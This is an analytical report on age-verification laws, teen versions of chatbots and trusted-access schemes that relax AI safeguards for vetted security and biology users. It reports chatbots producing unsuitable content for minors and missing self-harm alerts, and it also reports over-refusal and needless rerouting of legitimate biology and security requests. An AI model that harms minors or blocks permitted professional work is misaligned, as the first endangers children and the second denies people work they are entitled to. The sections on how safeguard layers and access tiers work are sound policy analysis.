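| Children with an account on an age-restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used such a platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Children who thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

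The law restricts accounts but lets children watch without one, so the small fall in use does not by itself show that the law failed. Children without an account may also see a less personalised feed. But only 3% of the children went from having an account to not using any age-restricted platform.

Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said the platform's check had got their age wrong. Australia is not yet a good test of strict age checks, because many children never went through one.

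There is little sign so far that harm has fallen. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing or offline activities, and 65% said the law had not affected them. Complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse in January and February 2026 were also much the same as a year earlier, according to EducationHQ's *Riddled with defects*. eSafety reasonably argues that it is too early to judge the law's outcomes while so many accounts remain.

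The survey has no comparison group, so some of the changes may have had other causes. Increased messaging could be a response to losing accounts or part of growing older. eSafety is also evaluating a law that it enforces, although Stanford University's Social Media Lab helped design the study and reviewed the report.

Private polls broadly agree with eSafety's results. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports that a Pureprofile survey in June found 78% of under-16s still used social media platforms. Only 31% had ever had a face scan, and nearly half of those said they had passed as over 16. Particle.news' *Australia’s Under‑16 Social Media Ban Faces Widespread Evasion* reports that in a poll by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, 61% of 12- to 15-year-olds who had previously had accounts still had access. The equivalent figure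 in eSafety's survey, which included younger children, was about 70%.

### Partial protection or displacement

Supporters argue that a law can protect many children without stopping all of them. The Australian government compared its age limit to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Critics reply that the checks burden everyone and move the children most at risk to worse places online. EducationHQ quotes the Australian senator Sarah Henderson, who warned of children being pushed into "unregulated and dangerous online spaces".

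Both sides could be right about different children. A 10-year-old who follows a link to a pornography site by accident will probably stop at the age check, whereas a 14-year-old who is looking for pornography may keep trying other sites. One boy in Ofcom's study visited 15 sites in one session.

Whether the checks reduce total harm depends on how many users stop, how many move, and how much worse the new sites are. In the American study, as many hours of viewing stopped as moved to sites without checks. At that ratio, total harm falls if an hour on the new sites is less than twice as harmful as an hour on the old ones. The ratio could be quite different for children.

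The supporters have the better case so far on pornography, especially for younger children, because half of those who visited pornography sites in Ofcom's study reached only sites with checks. There is little evidence either way on social media, because many children have not faced a strong check there.

The burden on adults is also poorly measured, unlike the price services pay for a check, which is typically about six pence. Only six of the 32 services in Ofcom's sample could provide data on how many appeals had succeeded. Nobody knows how many adults the other services wrongly turned away, or how many gave up because they did not want to show a stranger their face or passport.

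The burden could grow if legislators try to close every gap. Lueks and colleagues warn that legislators may be tempted to ban VPNs, which many companies need for remote work, or to block anonymous browsing and open-source operating systems. A VPN ban would not address the main problem in Australia. Of the children who still had accounts, only 7% said a VPN had helped them keep one, while about seven times as many said the platform had never asked their age.

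## Chatbots that behave differently for minors

A social network that enforces an age limit only has to decide whether to let a 15-year-old in. A company that offers a teen version of its chatbot has to classify the user and then ensure that the chatbot responds suitably in every conversation, on any subject. The company can mistake the 15-year-old for an adult, or it can classify them correctly and its model can still write something unsuitable.

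The share of minors' conversations that go wrong depends on three rates:

Joint failure rate = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *t*

Here *m* is the share of minors the company wrongly treats as adults, *a* is the share of their conversations that go wrong in the adult version, and *t* is the share that go wrong in the teen version. Suppose that when minors ask for romantic roleplay, the adult version provides it 80% of the time and the teen version 5% of the time. If the company misclassifies 10% of minors, the joint rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5%. A perfect age check would lower it to 5%, and a teen version that never provided romantic roleplay would lower it to 8%.

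The teen version is also more likely to fail in longer conversations. If a model fails in 1% of its replies, and the failures are independent, about 40% of conversations with 50 replies contain at least one failure.

### New York's twelve barred features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's chatbot law, S9051B, on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill text, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers generative AI systems that people use in ordinary language and that give "ongoing, adaptive responses". This includes ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions. The law exempts companies' internal systems, along with customer service bots and research or technical tools that cannot respond on other topics.

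A company may not offer a minor a chatbot with features that:

1. suggest it is human, alive or able to feel emotions, even as a fictional character
2. state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
3. present output as its personal opinion or as an emotional appeal
4. flatter the user
5. raise the user's emotions unprompted
6. use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago
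7. deceive minors about its being a machine without feelings
8. simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in other ways that the attorney general specifies
9. promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults
11. put user engagement ahead of its safety guardrails
12. produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

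Some of these bans cover much more than companionship. A school exercise in which a chatbot plays Abraham Lincoln seems to fall under the first ban, and an app that calls itself a student's tutor may fall under the second. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the text leaves unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

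It is also unclear how often a chatbot has to produce the barred output before the company breaks the law. The definition covers features that produce it "at any point" in an interaction, which suggests that one flattering sentence is enough. But the definition also uses the term "design features", so a company could argue that rare failures are not part of the design. If courts adopt the first reading, a company with a good model could still break the law, because even a good model will sometimes produce the barred output.

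The ban on using older personal information has no exception for safety, so it could keep a chatbot from noticing that a minor is getting worse. If a 15-year-old mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday, the chatbot is not allowed to use that information on Tuesday.

### Who counts as a minor in New York

New York's law bars the twelve features unless the company has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not a "covered minor". Users who have not been checked must therefore get the restricted version. The law firm Fox Rothschild reads the text the same way. The law defines a covered minor as a user the company actually knows is under 18. That definition alone would protect few children, since a company could avoid finding out users' ages.

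The Business Council of New York State argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing an earlier version of the bill, that the duty to check users' ages conflicts with the "actual knowledge" standard. The two seem compatible, because the duty to check protects users whose age is unknown, while the "actual knowledge" wording protects a company that ran a permitted check and honestly got the wrong answer.

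The permitted methods are those in New York's SAFE for Kids Act and its rules for social media, which take effect on January 25, 2027. The state's error limits, such as 2% for ages 14 and 15, would therefore seem to apply to chatbots too. It is less clear whether a chatbot company could presume that a user is an adult when every check is inconclusive. That presumption would give some teenagers the twelve features without any evidence that they are adults.

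For the first 24 days, companies can use any "reasonable" method that guards against circumvention and keeps little data. They can accept a user's claim to be a minor, but not a claim to be an adult. They must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the company. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) described this as an option that does not depend solely on a government ID. The law's text is weaker, because an outside vendor could apparently inspect a passport as long as it withheld the user's name from the chatbot company.

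The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, five times the maximum for addictive social media feeds. A court can also order a company to repay money, compensate users, and destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. Penalties could also include shutting the chatbot down, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The act does not specify whether violations are counted per child, per conversation or per reply, which could change the total penalty by a factor of thousands.

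### California's Adam's Law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. The law requires a company to either determine each user's age or give every user the protections for children, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

The second option would be unattractive for a general-purpose chatbot because the protections would apply to adults too. They include default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, no notifications, and no memory of earlier conversations. A company that chooses this option may not change these defaults until it actually knows that the user is not a child, so an adult who wants to work with the chatbot all afternoon would still have to prove their age.

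Under California's approach, companies that determine a user's age start with the age bracket that a phone or computer passes to apps. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that when this signal cannot establish the user's age, particularly in a web browser, the company must meet the standard in the state's social media law. The proposed rules under that law accept facial age estimation, government ID and cryptographic proofs, but not self-declaration.

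The same teenager could therefore get different treatment in the app and on the website. The device signal relies on a self-declared birth date, so a 15-year-old whose phone has the wrong date may get the adult version in the app. On the website, the same 15-year-old could have to take a face scan.

Adam's Law also differs from New York's law in requiring "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, such as simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The duty is to try to prevent such behaviour, so one bad reply would not by itself prove a breach.

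| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Users of unknown age | Treated as minors | Company must determine their age or protect everyone |
| Behaviour | Twelve features barred outright | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour |
| Flattery | Barred | Only if excessive and disproportionate to the context |
| Memory | No older personal or health information | Off by default, with an exception for safety |
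| Time limits | None | One hour per session, two hours a day by default |
| Maximum penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per affected child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm |
| Start | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with most duties from July 1 |

California's wording is better suited to a system whose output nobody can fully predict. California also requires checks on whether the measures work. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess its risks to children and document how it reduced them. An outside auditor must examine each chatbot by 2029 and every two years after that, although companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The public will see only summaries of the audits.

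A company that keeps all minors out avoids most of these duties, though it must still check ages and publish a description of how it does so. Keeping minors out is therefore cheaper than building a good version for teens, and some smaller companies will probably choose to do it.

### Other laws and proposals

LaCasse reports that twelve American states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026, and Eichen and Leong note that Colorado's also requires age estimation. In Congress, the proposed SAFE KIDS Act would require chatbot companies to treat unverified users as children, according to the Office of Senator Curtis (2026). It is separate from New York's similarly named act.

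Since March 2026, industry codes registered by eSafety in Australia have required AI companion chatbots to keep under-18s away from sexual and self-harm material. Britain's "highly effective" standard applies to a chatbot only if the Online Safety Act covers that kind of service, as it does pornography sites and services for user-made content. The British government's plan to restrict simulated romance would reach further. NYU CSMaP's *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* describes this gap in coverage as general, because legislators wrote the existing rules for platforms, and a chatbot produces its content itself.

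### How OpenAI predicts age

OpenAI's predictor classifies users as adults or minors without asking most of them for a document. According to OpenAI's help page, it may use the general topics a user discusses, as well as how long the account has existed and its activity. It also uses the age the user stated but can override it, so someone who entered an adult's birth date may still get the teen version.

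The prediction can change, so an account that has been in the adult version for months may move to the teen version. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. This lets OpenAI correct early mistakes as it gathers evidence, but an adult can also lose access to the adult version after a change in habits. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had ended up in the teen version and objected to the invasion of privacy needed to get out. Nobody seems to have published how often this happens.

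In January 2026, OpenAI wrote that wrongly classified adults would "always" have a fast, simple way to correct the error. The company now states on its help page that verification is not available for every account. An adult whose account was moved out of the adult version can verify their age at any time, but others have to check their settings for the option. Persona, the outside company that runs the checks, deletes the ID or selfie within seven days and passes on only a birth date or an age prediction.

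Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops running the predictor on that account. This protects adults' privacy, but it also removes the means of catching a minor who was wrongly verified as an adult. If an older brother takes the selfie for a 15-year-old's account, the account could remain in the adult version indefinitely, even if the 15-year-old often writes about ninth-grade homework.

Neither of OpenAI's pages gives an error rate. The technology news site The Decoder, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. The 12% figure dates from before OpenAI postponed its planned "adult mode" for erotic content, and the system may have improved since.

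A rate of 12% would probably be too high for New York. If a chatbot's young users were spread evenly over the ages 13 to 17, a method that just met the state's limit at each age would misclassify 5.6% of them as adults. A method could average 12% and still comply only if more than half of those users were 17. OpenAI could show whether it meets the limits by publishing its rates by year of age, which would take little effort.

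### Other companies

Meta restricts how its models talk to teenagers. It also bars teenagers from its AI characters unless a parent approves, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Correctly identifying minors does little to protect them, however, if the rules for minors are bad. NYU CSMaP cites a Reuters investigation that found Meta's internal policies had allowed its chatbot to have "sensual" conversations with users known to be minors.

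Many companies have simply relied on their terms of use. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) notes that the policies of Google, Microsoft, Perplexity, OpenAI and Meta typically prohibit children from using their chatbots, but that these policies depend on actual knowledge of a user's age. A company that never asks users their age can therefore have many young users despite a strict policy.

### Judging age from a child's voice

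Young children tend to talk to chatbots instead of typing, so a company might try to judge their age from their speech. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three general-purpose models that process audio directly can do this: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio Preview and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni.

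The recordings came from 28 children aged 5 to 10 and 250 schoolchildren aged roughly 8 to 11. For each clip, the researchers asked the models whether the speaker was over 13, whether they were over 18, and how old they were. The researchers asked each question three times. The table shows how often the models wrongly answered that a child was over 13, excluding cases where they gave no usable answer.

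| Recording | Gemini | GPT-4o | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 8–11, about 30 seconds | 11.6% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Ages 8–11, about 6 seconds | 15.5% | 42.5% | 29.7% |
| Ages 5–10, scripted | 3.6% | – | 23.8% |
| Ages 5–10, spontaneous | 9.5% | – | 39.5% |
| Ages 5–10, nine sound conditions | 6.1% | – | 17.4% |

Longer clips helped, especially for GPT-4o. The sound of a voice also carried information that the words did not. When Gemini and GPT-4o received only transcripts of the 30-second clips, each classified these children as over 13 about 52% of the time. Any product that converts speech to text before passing it to a model may therefore have trouble recognizing that a user is under 13.

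Gemini's error rate in the last row is 6.1% per answer, but the researchers asked about each child 27 times, and 67.9% of the children passed as over 13 at least once. If the errors had been independent, about 82% would have done so, which means some children were consistently easier to misjudge than others. Taking the majority of the 27 answers would have classified every child correctly. On the 6-second clips of older children, however, a majority of three answers still misclassified between 12% and 38%, depending on the model.

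Asking two different questions worked better than repeating one. When the researchers counted a child as over 13 only if the model answered "yes" and estimated an age of at least 13, the error rate fell below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and recording. In Nemotron's worst case, 23.6% of the children still passed at least once.

### Counting non-answers

The highest error rate, GPT-4o's 42.5%, depends heavily on excluding attempts in which the model gave no usable answer. In 750 attempts, GPT-4o wrongly answered that the child was over 13 in 110, answered correctly in 149, and gave no usable answer in 491.

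| What the product does with a non-answer | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out of the count | 110 ÷ 259 | 42.5% |
| Treats the user as a child | 110 ÷ 750 | 14.7% |
| Treats the user as an adult | (110 + 491) ÷ 750 | 80.1% |

An error rate therefore means little unless the company also explains how it counted inconclusive results. New York's rules already use both of the stricter ways of counting them. The test that applies to every method excludes inconclusive results, which gives an error rate of 42.5% here, and the test for at least one method counts them as errors, which gives 80.1%.

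Most of the non-answers were technical failures, not refusals by the model. In either case, a product still has to decide how to treat the user, and that choice can determine the error rate. Because GPT-4o's successor refused every yes-or-no question about the 5- to 10-year-olds, its error rate for that group is 0% if the product treats these users as children and 100% if it treats them as adults.

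Treating non-answers as children looks best in this test partly because every speaker was under 13, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored perfectly. The test doesn't measure how many adults a voice check would reject. Because the oldest children were about 11, it also doesn't measure how well a check would separate a 12-year-old from a 14-year-old. The models were general-purpose and worked from a single clip, whereas a company could combine a purpose-built voice model with an account's history.

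Two unplanned events in the study may matter more for regulators than its error rates. At first, a fault in a software library garbled the recordings before they reached Gemini, which then estimated an average age of 36.8 for children who were about 7. Gemini gave no warning and described some of the children as having the resonant voices of mature adults. OpenAI also replaced its audio model in the middle of the study. New York requires certification once a year, but a company can change a model or a library at any time in between. A certificate should therefore name the versions tested, and a significant change should require a new test.

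### When the teen version misbehaves

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, has tested how a chatbot behaves once the company knows that a user is young. It ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT before and after the teen version launched in August 2026. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. Others failed, and some got worse with the new version.

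The most serious failures involved alerts to parents. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent. She told ChatGPT that she had cut herself and wanted to go deeper, and discussed it for 15 minutes without triggering an alert. Another tester's messages about making a plan to end it didn't trigger one either. Some conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder went on for an hour.

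The institute received no alerts in such conversations on more than a dozen new accounts. If the tests were independent, a system that catches more than about a fifth of these conversations would be unlikely to produce that result. Real teenagers may write differently from adult testers, and alerts might work better on accounts with a longer history. Common Sense Media also had a stake in the result, since it had campaigned for New York's law in its *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). But the testers' messages were explicit enough that a parent would reasonably expect an alert.

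California's law may not fix this. A company must notify a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line if it "determines" that there is a credible and imminent threat. A company whose detection system misses the danger won't make that determination. The law's risk assessments and audits will therefore have to test detection with messages like the institute's.

Such tests need to be large, like tests of age checks. Showing with the same 95% confidence that a chatbot engages in one barred behaviour in less than 1% of conversations takes about 300 conversations without a failure. Testing for New York's twelve features would take about 3,600 conversations for each new version of the model. A large company can automate most of this, but New York's law does not require any such test.

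States can also sue companies after the fact. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. A company that advertises protections for teenagers may be easier to sue when those protections fail than one that promised none.

### Should chatbots check ages at all?

Ambrose, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues that legislators are copying a flawed approach from social media. ID checks already raise privacy and access problems, and chatbots add another because it is hard to decide what to restrict in a conversation. A question about sexual orientation might count as sexual content, and a question about a war might count as violent content, so a cautious company could withhold useful answers. Ambrose adds that a safe chatbot may help teenagers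 who cannot find a therapist, and that more than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental-health professionals.

ITIF would instead have parents set a "child flag" on a device, which apps with age-restricted content would have to respect. Adults would not need to prove their age. But the flag is optional, so apps would treat every child without one as an adult. If half of parents set it, *m* in the formula above is at least 50% before any child tries to bypass it. Device makers could turn the flag on by default for children's accounts, but they would have to know which accounts those are.

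Child-safety groups argue that some chatbots are too dangerous to leave to parental controls. Yanes cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, called for "strong, privacy-protective age assurance" in a New York State Senate announcement of the bill. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* quotes Garcia, a bereaved mother, who told a Senate subcommittee that proper age verification to keep under-18s off chatbots would save many lives.

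The survey shows that many teenagers use these products, but not how many come to harm. An age check helps only if the version minors get is safer, and the institute's results suggest that ChatGPT's version for minors is not yet reliably safer. Keeping minors out, as Garcia proposes, would avoid that problem but also cut them off from homework help and other ordinary uses.

Considering the barred behaviours separately resolves part of the dispute. No adult needs a chatbot that encourages suicide or advises against seeing a doctor, so a law can ban these behaviours for everyone without checking anyone's age. But many adults want romance, fictional characters and long-term memory. The case for an age check is strongest for romance and sexual content. It is weakest for a flattering remark or a chatbot playing Abraham Lincoln, where mistaking an adult for a minor, or a minor for an adult, does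 little harm.

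## Safeguards that depend on identity, profession or purpose

A chatbot's age check mainly protects the user. Other safeguards protect people who may never use the chatbot, such as the customers of a bank whose servers someone wants to break into. Age does little to distinguish the attacker from the bank's security staff, since they may be the same age.

AI companies have therefore set up trusted access schemes, which relax some safeguards for users they have vetted. The underlying model can be the same for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Fable 5.2 are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Which version a customer gets depends on vetting.

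### Four facts about a user

Identity is who the user is, whether a person or an organisation, and includes recorded details such as nationality. Profession is the work the user does and who they do it for. Purpose is what the user means to do with the answer.

| | Age | Identity | Profession | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an official record? | Nearly always | Usually | For some jobs, such as doctor | No |
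| Does it change? | Yes, on a known date | Rarely | Yes, with every new job | Yes, even between two requests |
| Can someone lend it? | Yes, by sharing an account or ID | Yes, in the same way | Yes, by sharing a work account | No, but anyone can claim a good one |
| Does it predict harm? | Fairly well, for harm to the user | Poorly | Somewhat | Very well, if anyone could know it |

The company would most like to know a user's purpose. Identity and profession are partial substitutes. A name reveals almost nothing about intentions, but checking it is useful because people who have shown a passport know the company can trace them, and someone the company has banned cannot easily return with a new account. A profession gives a user a legitimate reason to ask, but it may also give them the skill to do damage.

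Age is also the easiest of the four to keep up to date. Adults remain adults, so one correct check can last for the life of the account. A check of profession can go out of date, since a penetration tester, who attacks systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses, may change jobs a month later.

### Access for cybersecurity work

The three largest schemes for security work are OpenAI's Daybreak, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. OpenAI and Anthropic divide theirs into tiers.

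| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Adults and organisations for the Blue tier, organisations only for Red | Individuals and organisations for Defense Access, organisations only for Red Team and Specialized Access | Governments and other organisations |
| What the company checks | Identity, account security and intended work | Identity or business registration, intended work and, for higher tiers, evidence of expertise | The organisation's security history and ethical record |
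| What approval unlocks | Fewer refusals and, in Red, specialised models | Malware analysis, then exploit development, then testing of systems such as power grids | A cybersecurity model and a tool that repairs code |
| What control remains | Monitoring, some refusals, no sharing of access | Data retention by default, some refusals, bans on uses such as extortion | Partners must track employees' use and may not share access |

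Whether a user can get help developing an exploit, a method of taking advantage of a software flaw, depends heavily on their access tier. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests in a test, including requests to develop exploits. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. The specialised model in the Red tier completed 95.0%.

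Blue made so little difference because it removed only one of OpenAI's two layers of safeguards. It removed the system that screens requests before that model answers, but left in place the model's training to refuse. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less. OpenAI chose the requests itself, and the result measures only the models' willingness to answer, but it does show that "vetted" users can get two very different kinds of access.

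The tier a user needs can also rise as models improve, so the same user can face stricter safeguards after an upgrade. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol, but reduced refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol require Red. Even after approval, reduced refusals are off by default. An administrator has to enable them, and in OpenAI's coding app the user then has to switch them on. This keeps the standard safeguards in place for the rest of the user's work.

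Security work has no general licence, so Anthropic accepts private substitutes. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report, contract or client reference. These requirements seem reasonable, though the one-year minimum excludes skilled groups that started more recently.

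Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. Refused applicants can try again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. OpenAI gives applicants less information, and says its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. A security researcher whom OpenAI refuses can only hope for another attempt, whereas New York law gives an 18-year-old the right to appeal if a social network mistakes them for a child.

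### Access for biology

Biology schemes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. OpenAI verifies the applicant's identity and affiliation, and the research has to fit the institution's mission. The contract requires the institution to run basic controls against misuse by insiders, name someone to oversee access, and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. If someone's use of the access breaches the terms and harms a third party, the institution has to cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this.

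OpenAI has a separate scheme for its specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the model was at first limited to business customers in the United States, and eligible organisations worldwide have had access since September. During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form required a named person accountable for safety and a government ID check on whoever submitted it.

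Anthropic vets organisations through a Life Sciences Verification Program. When it enrolled the first participants, Anthropic explained that it had built the programme with the US government because its Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. Google's process is less open to applications. Google DeepMind (2026) offers its models to trusted partners working to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats, and *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had formed more than 15 partnerships in a year.

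These schemes give AI companies a reason to keep user data, whereas under age assurance laws a platform can delete a selfie once it has established that the user is an adult. A user's purpose can change after approval, so AI companies want to keep monitoring use. Anthropic stores Mythos users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, though some customers can get an exemption. A digital wallet could perhaps prove that someone is a registered doctor without revealing their name, but the company would struggle to notice misuse spread over several sessions if it could not link that doctor's requests.

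Some safeguards send an unvetted user's request to a different model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it rerouted questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an earlier model, which led to a backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Rerouting harms wrongly flagged users less than a refusal would, since they still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. IntuitionLabs writes that an update in August cut rerouted biology requests by about 85%. If the update did not let through many more dangerous requests, most of the earlier rerouting of biology requests was unnecessary.

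### A researcher, a student and an employee

Some independent researchers earn rewards by finding flaws in companies' software. Their age and identity are easy to check, but neither distinguishes them from criminals. They have no licence, although past rewards and published findings are decent evidence of their profession. They can apply for OpenAI's Blue tier and Anthropic's Defense Access, but not for the tiers meant for developing exploits, because those require an organisation. Both companies can defend this rule by arguing that an employer can supervise its staff, but it still falsely rejects every legitimate researcher who works alone and needs the higher tier.

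The most important fact in her case is whether the software's owner has agreed to the test. The same request can serve a paid job or, if the owner hasn't agreed, a crime. Anthropic asks organisations with their own testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation concerns the target more than the user, and it seems a better guide to harm than a job title. However, Anthropic relies on the organisation's word, and a scheme could ask for the written permission itself when the risk is high.

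A biology student is harder to classify. He has no profession yet, and a question he asks while studying for an exam may be identical to one from someone with worse intentions. OpenAI's biology terms allow scientific education under an institution's supervision, so his university can in effect vouch for him. If it has not applied, he gets the standard safeguards even if he is honest. This probably affects a first-year student little, because introductory coursework rarely touches the restricted subjects, but it could hinder a doctoral student working on viruses much more. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

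Suppose a bank's security engineer passes every check. He is 35, his passport and job are genuine, and when he applies he wants only to protect the bank. A year later, after a dispute with his manager, he uses the same access to prepare an attack. The original check was accurate, and repeating it would not reveal the problem, because only his purpose has changed.

Such cases become likely as a scheme grows. Suppose 650 organisations each give access to 20 people, and one person in 10,000 turns malicious each year. Among those 13,000 people, an average of 1.3 would turn malicious each year, with about a 73% chance of at least one in a given year. Giving access to fewer people would lower this risk, but better vetting at the start would not.

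The companies limit how many people have access and supervise use to different degrees. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25, and requires background checks for both. Google requires its partners to give access only to their internal security teams. Anthropic's Defense Access has no default cap, and on the Team plan it extends to every user, including people who never do security work. A larger customer can avoid this with the Enterprise plan, which assigns access by role.

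Detecting misuse by the engineer probably requires the AI company and the bank to cooperate. Anthropic or OpenAI can see his requests but may not know which systems he is supposed to test, while the bank knows his assignments but may never read his requests. OpenAI's biology terms partly address this by requiring the institution to monitor access and report misuse quickly.

### What the companies publish

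The companies describe their requirements in detail but publish little about results. Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) reports that Google had more than 650 partners in its cybersecurity scheme by September 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that about 200 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos in June.

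These figures count participants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe their schemes without giving totals for applications, refusals, successful second attempts, withdrawn approvals or detected misuse, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the schemes wrongly refuse a defender or accept an attacker. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models. This suggests that false rejections are common among people without special access, but it does not show how common.

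Anthropic explains some of its reasons for refusing organisations. An earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* listed being unable to confirm an organisation's identity as one reason. It also described a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on. A genuine, competent and law-abiding organisation can therefore still fail to qualify.

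The checks can also go wrong. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, use a physical security key and verify their identity, including through a government ID check. OpenAI later found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Blue access from the affected accounts. It apologised and invited people to reapply, but did not say how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have been refused.

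Keeping some details secret makes sense, because a description of what triggers a ban would help people avoid one. But publishing yearly totals of applications, refusals and confirmed misuse would barely help an attacker.

### When the target is rare

Even a very accurate check produces mostly false alarms if its targets are rare. Suppose a check catches 99% of its targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The table shows the results for a million users when the check is used to find minors (20% of users) and when it is used to find malicious users (one in 10,000).

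| | Looking for minors | Looking for malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 200,000 | 100 |
| Targets flagged | 198,000 | 99 |
| Other users flagged | 8,000 | 9,999 |
| Share of flagged users who are targets | 96% | 1% |
| Targets missed | 2,000 | 1 |

The share of flagged users who are targets comes from a simple formula, in which *b* is the share of targets among all users:

Share = (0.99 × *b*) ÷ (0.99 × *b* + 0.01 × (1 − *b*))

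A company could reasonably give everyone flagged as a minor the teen version of its chatbot, since it would be wrong about only one flagged user in 25. But if it banned everyone flagged as malicious, 99 of every 100 banned users would be innocent.

A second check of the flagged users helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it flags 98 malicious users and 100 others again, so about half of those flagged twice are malicious. It also misses one malicious user the first check caught. But the second check will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, as with face scans.

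The base rate also differs among people who apply for trusted access. Malicious users have an unusual reason to apply, though having to show a passport should deter many of them. If one applicant in 100 were malicious, half of the applicants flagged by the original check would be malicious. Without figures on confirmed misuse, a company's estimate of the base rate is largely a guess.

The table shows far fewer false acceptances for malicious users, but each one may do far more harm. A 15-year-old who gets the adult version of a chatbot may read something unsuitable. That can be serious, especially if the subject is suicide, but the harm falls mainly on one person. An attacker with help from a capable model could shut down a hospital's computers, and someone who made a dangerous pathogen could harm people around the world. In the example, missing one attacker does more harm than missing 2,000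 minors if the attacker causes over 2,000 times the harm that the average missed minor suffers, which is easily possible with a pathogen.

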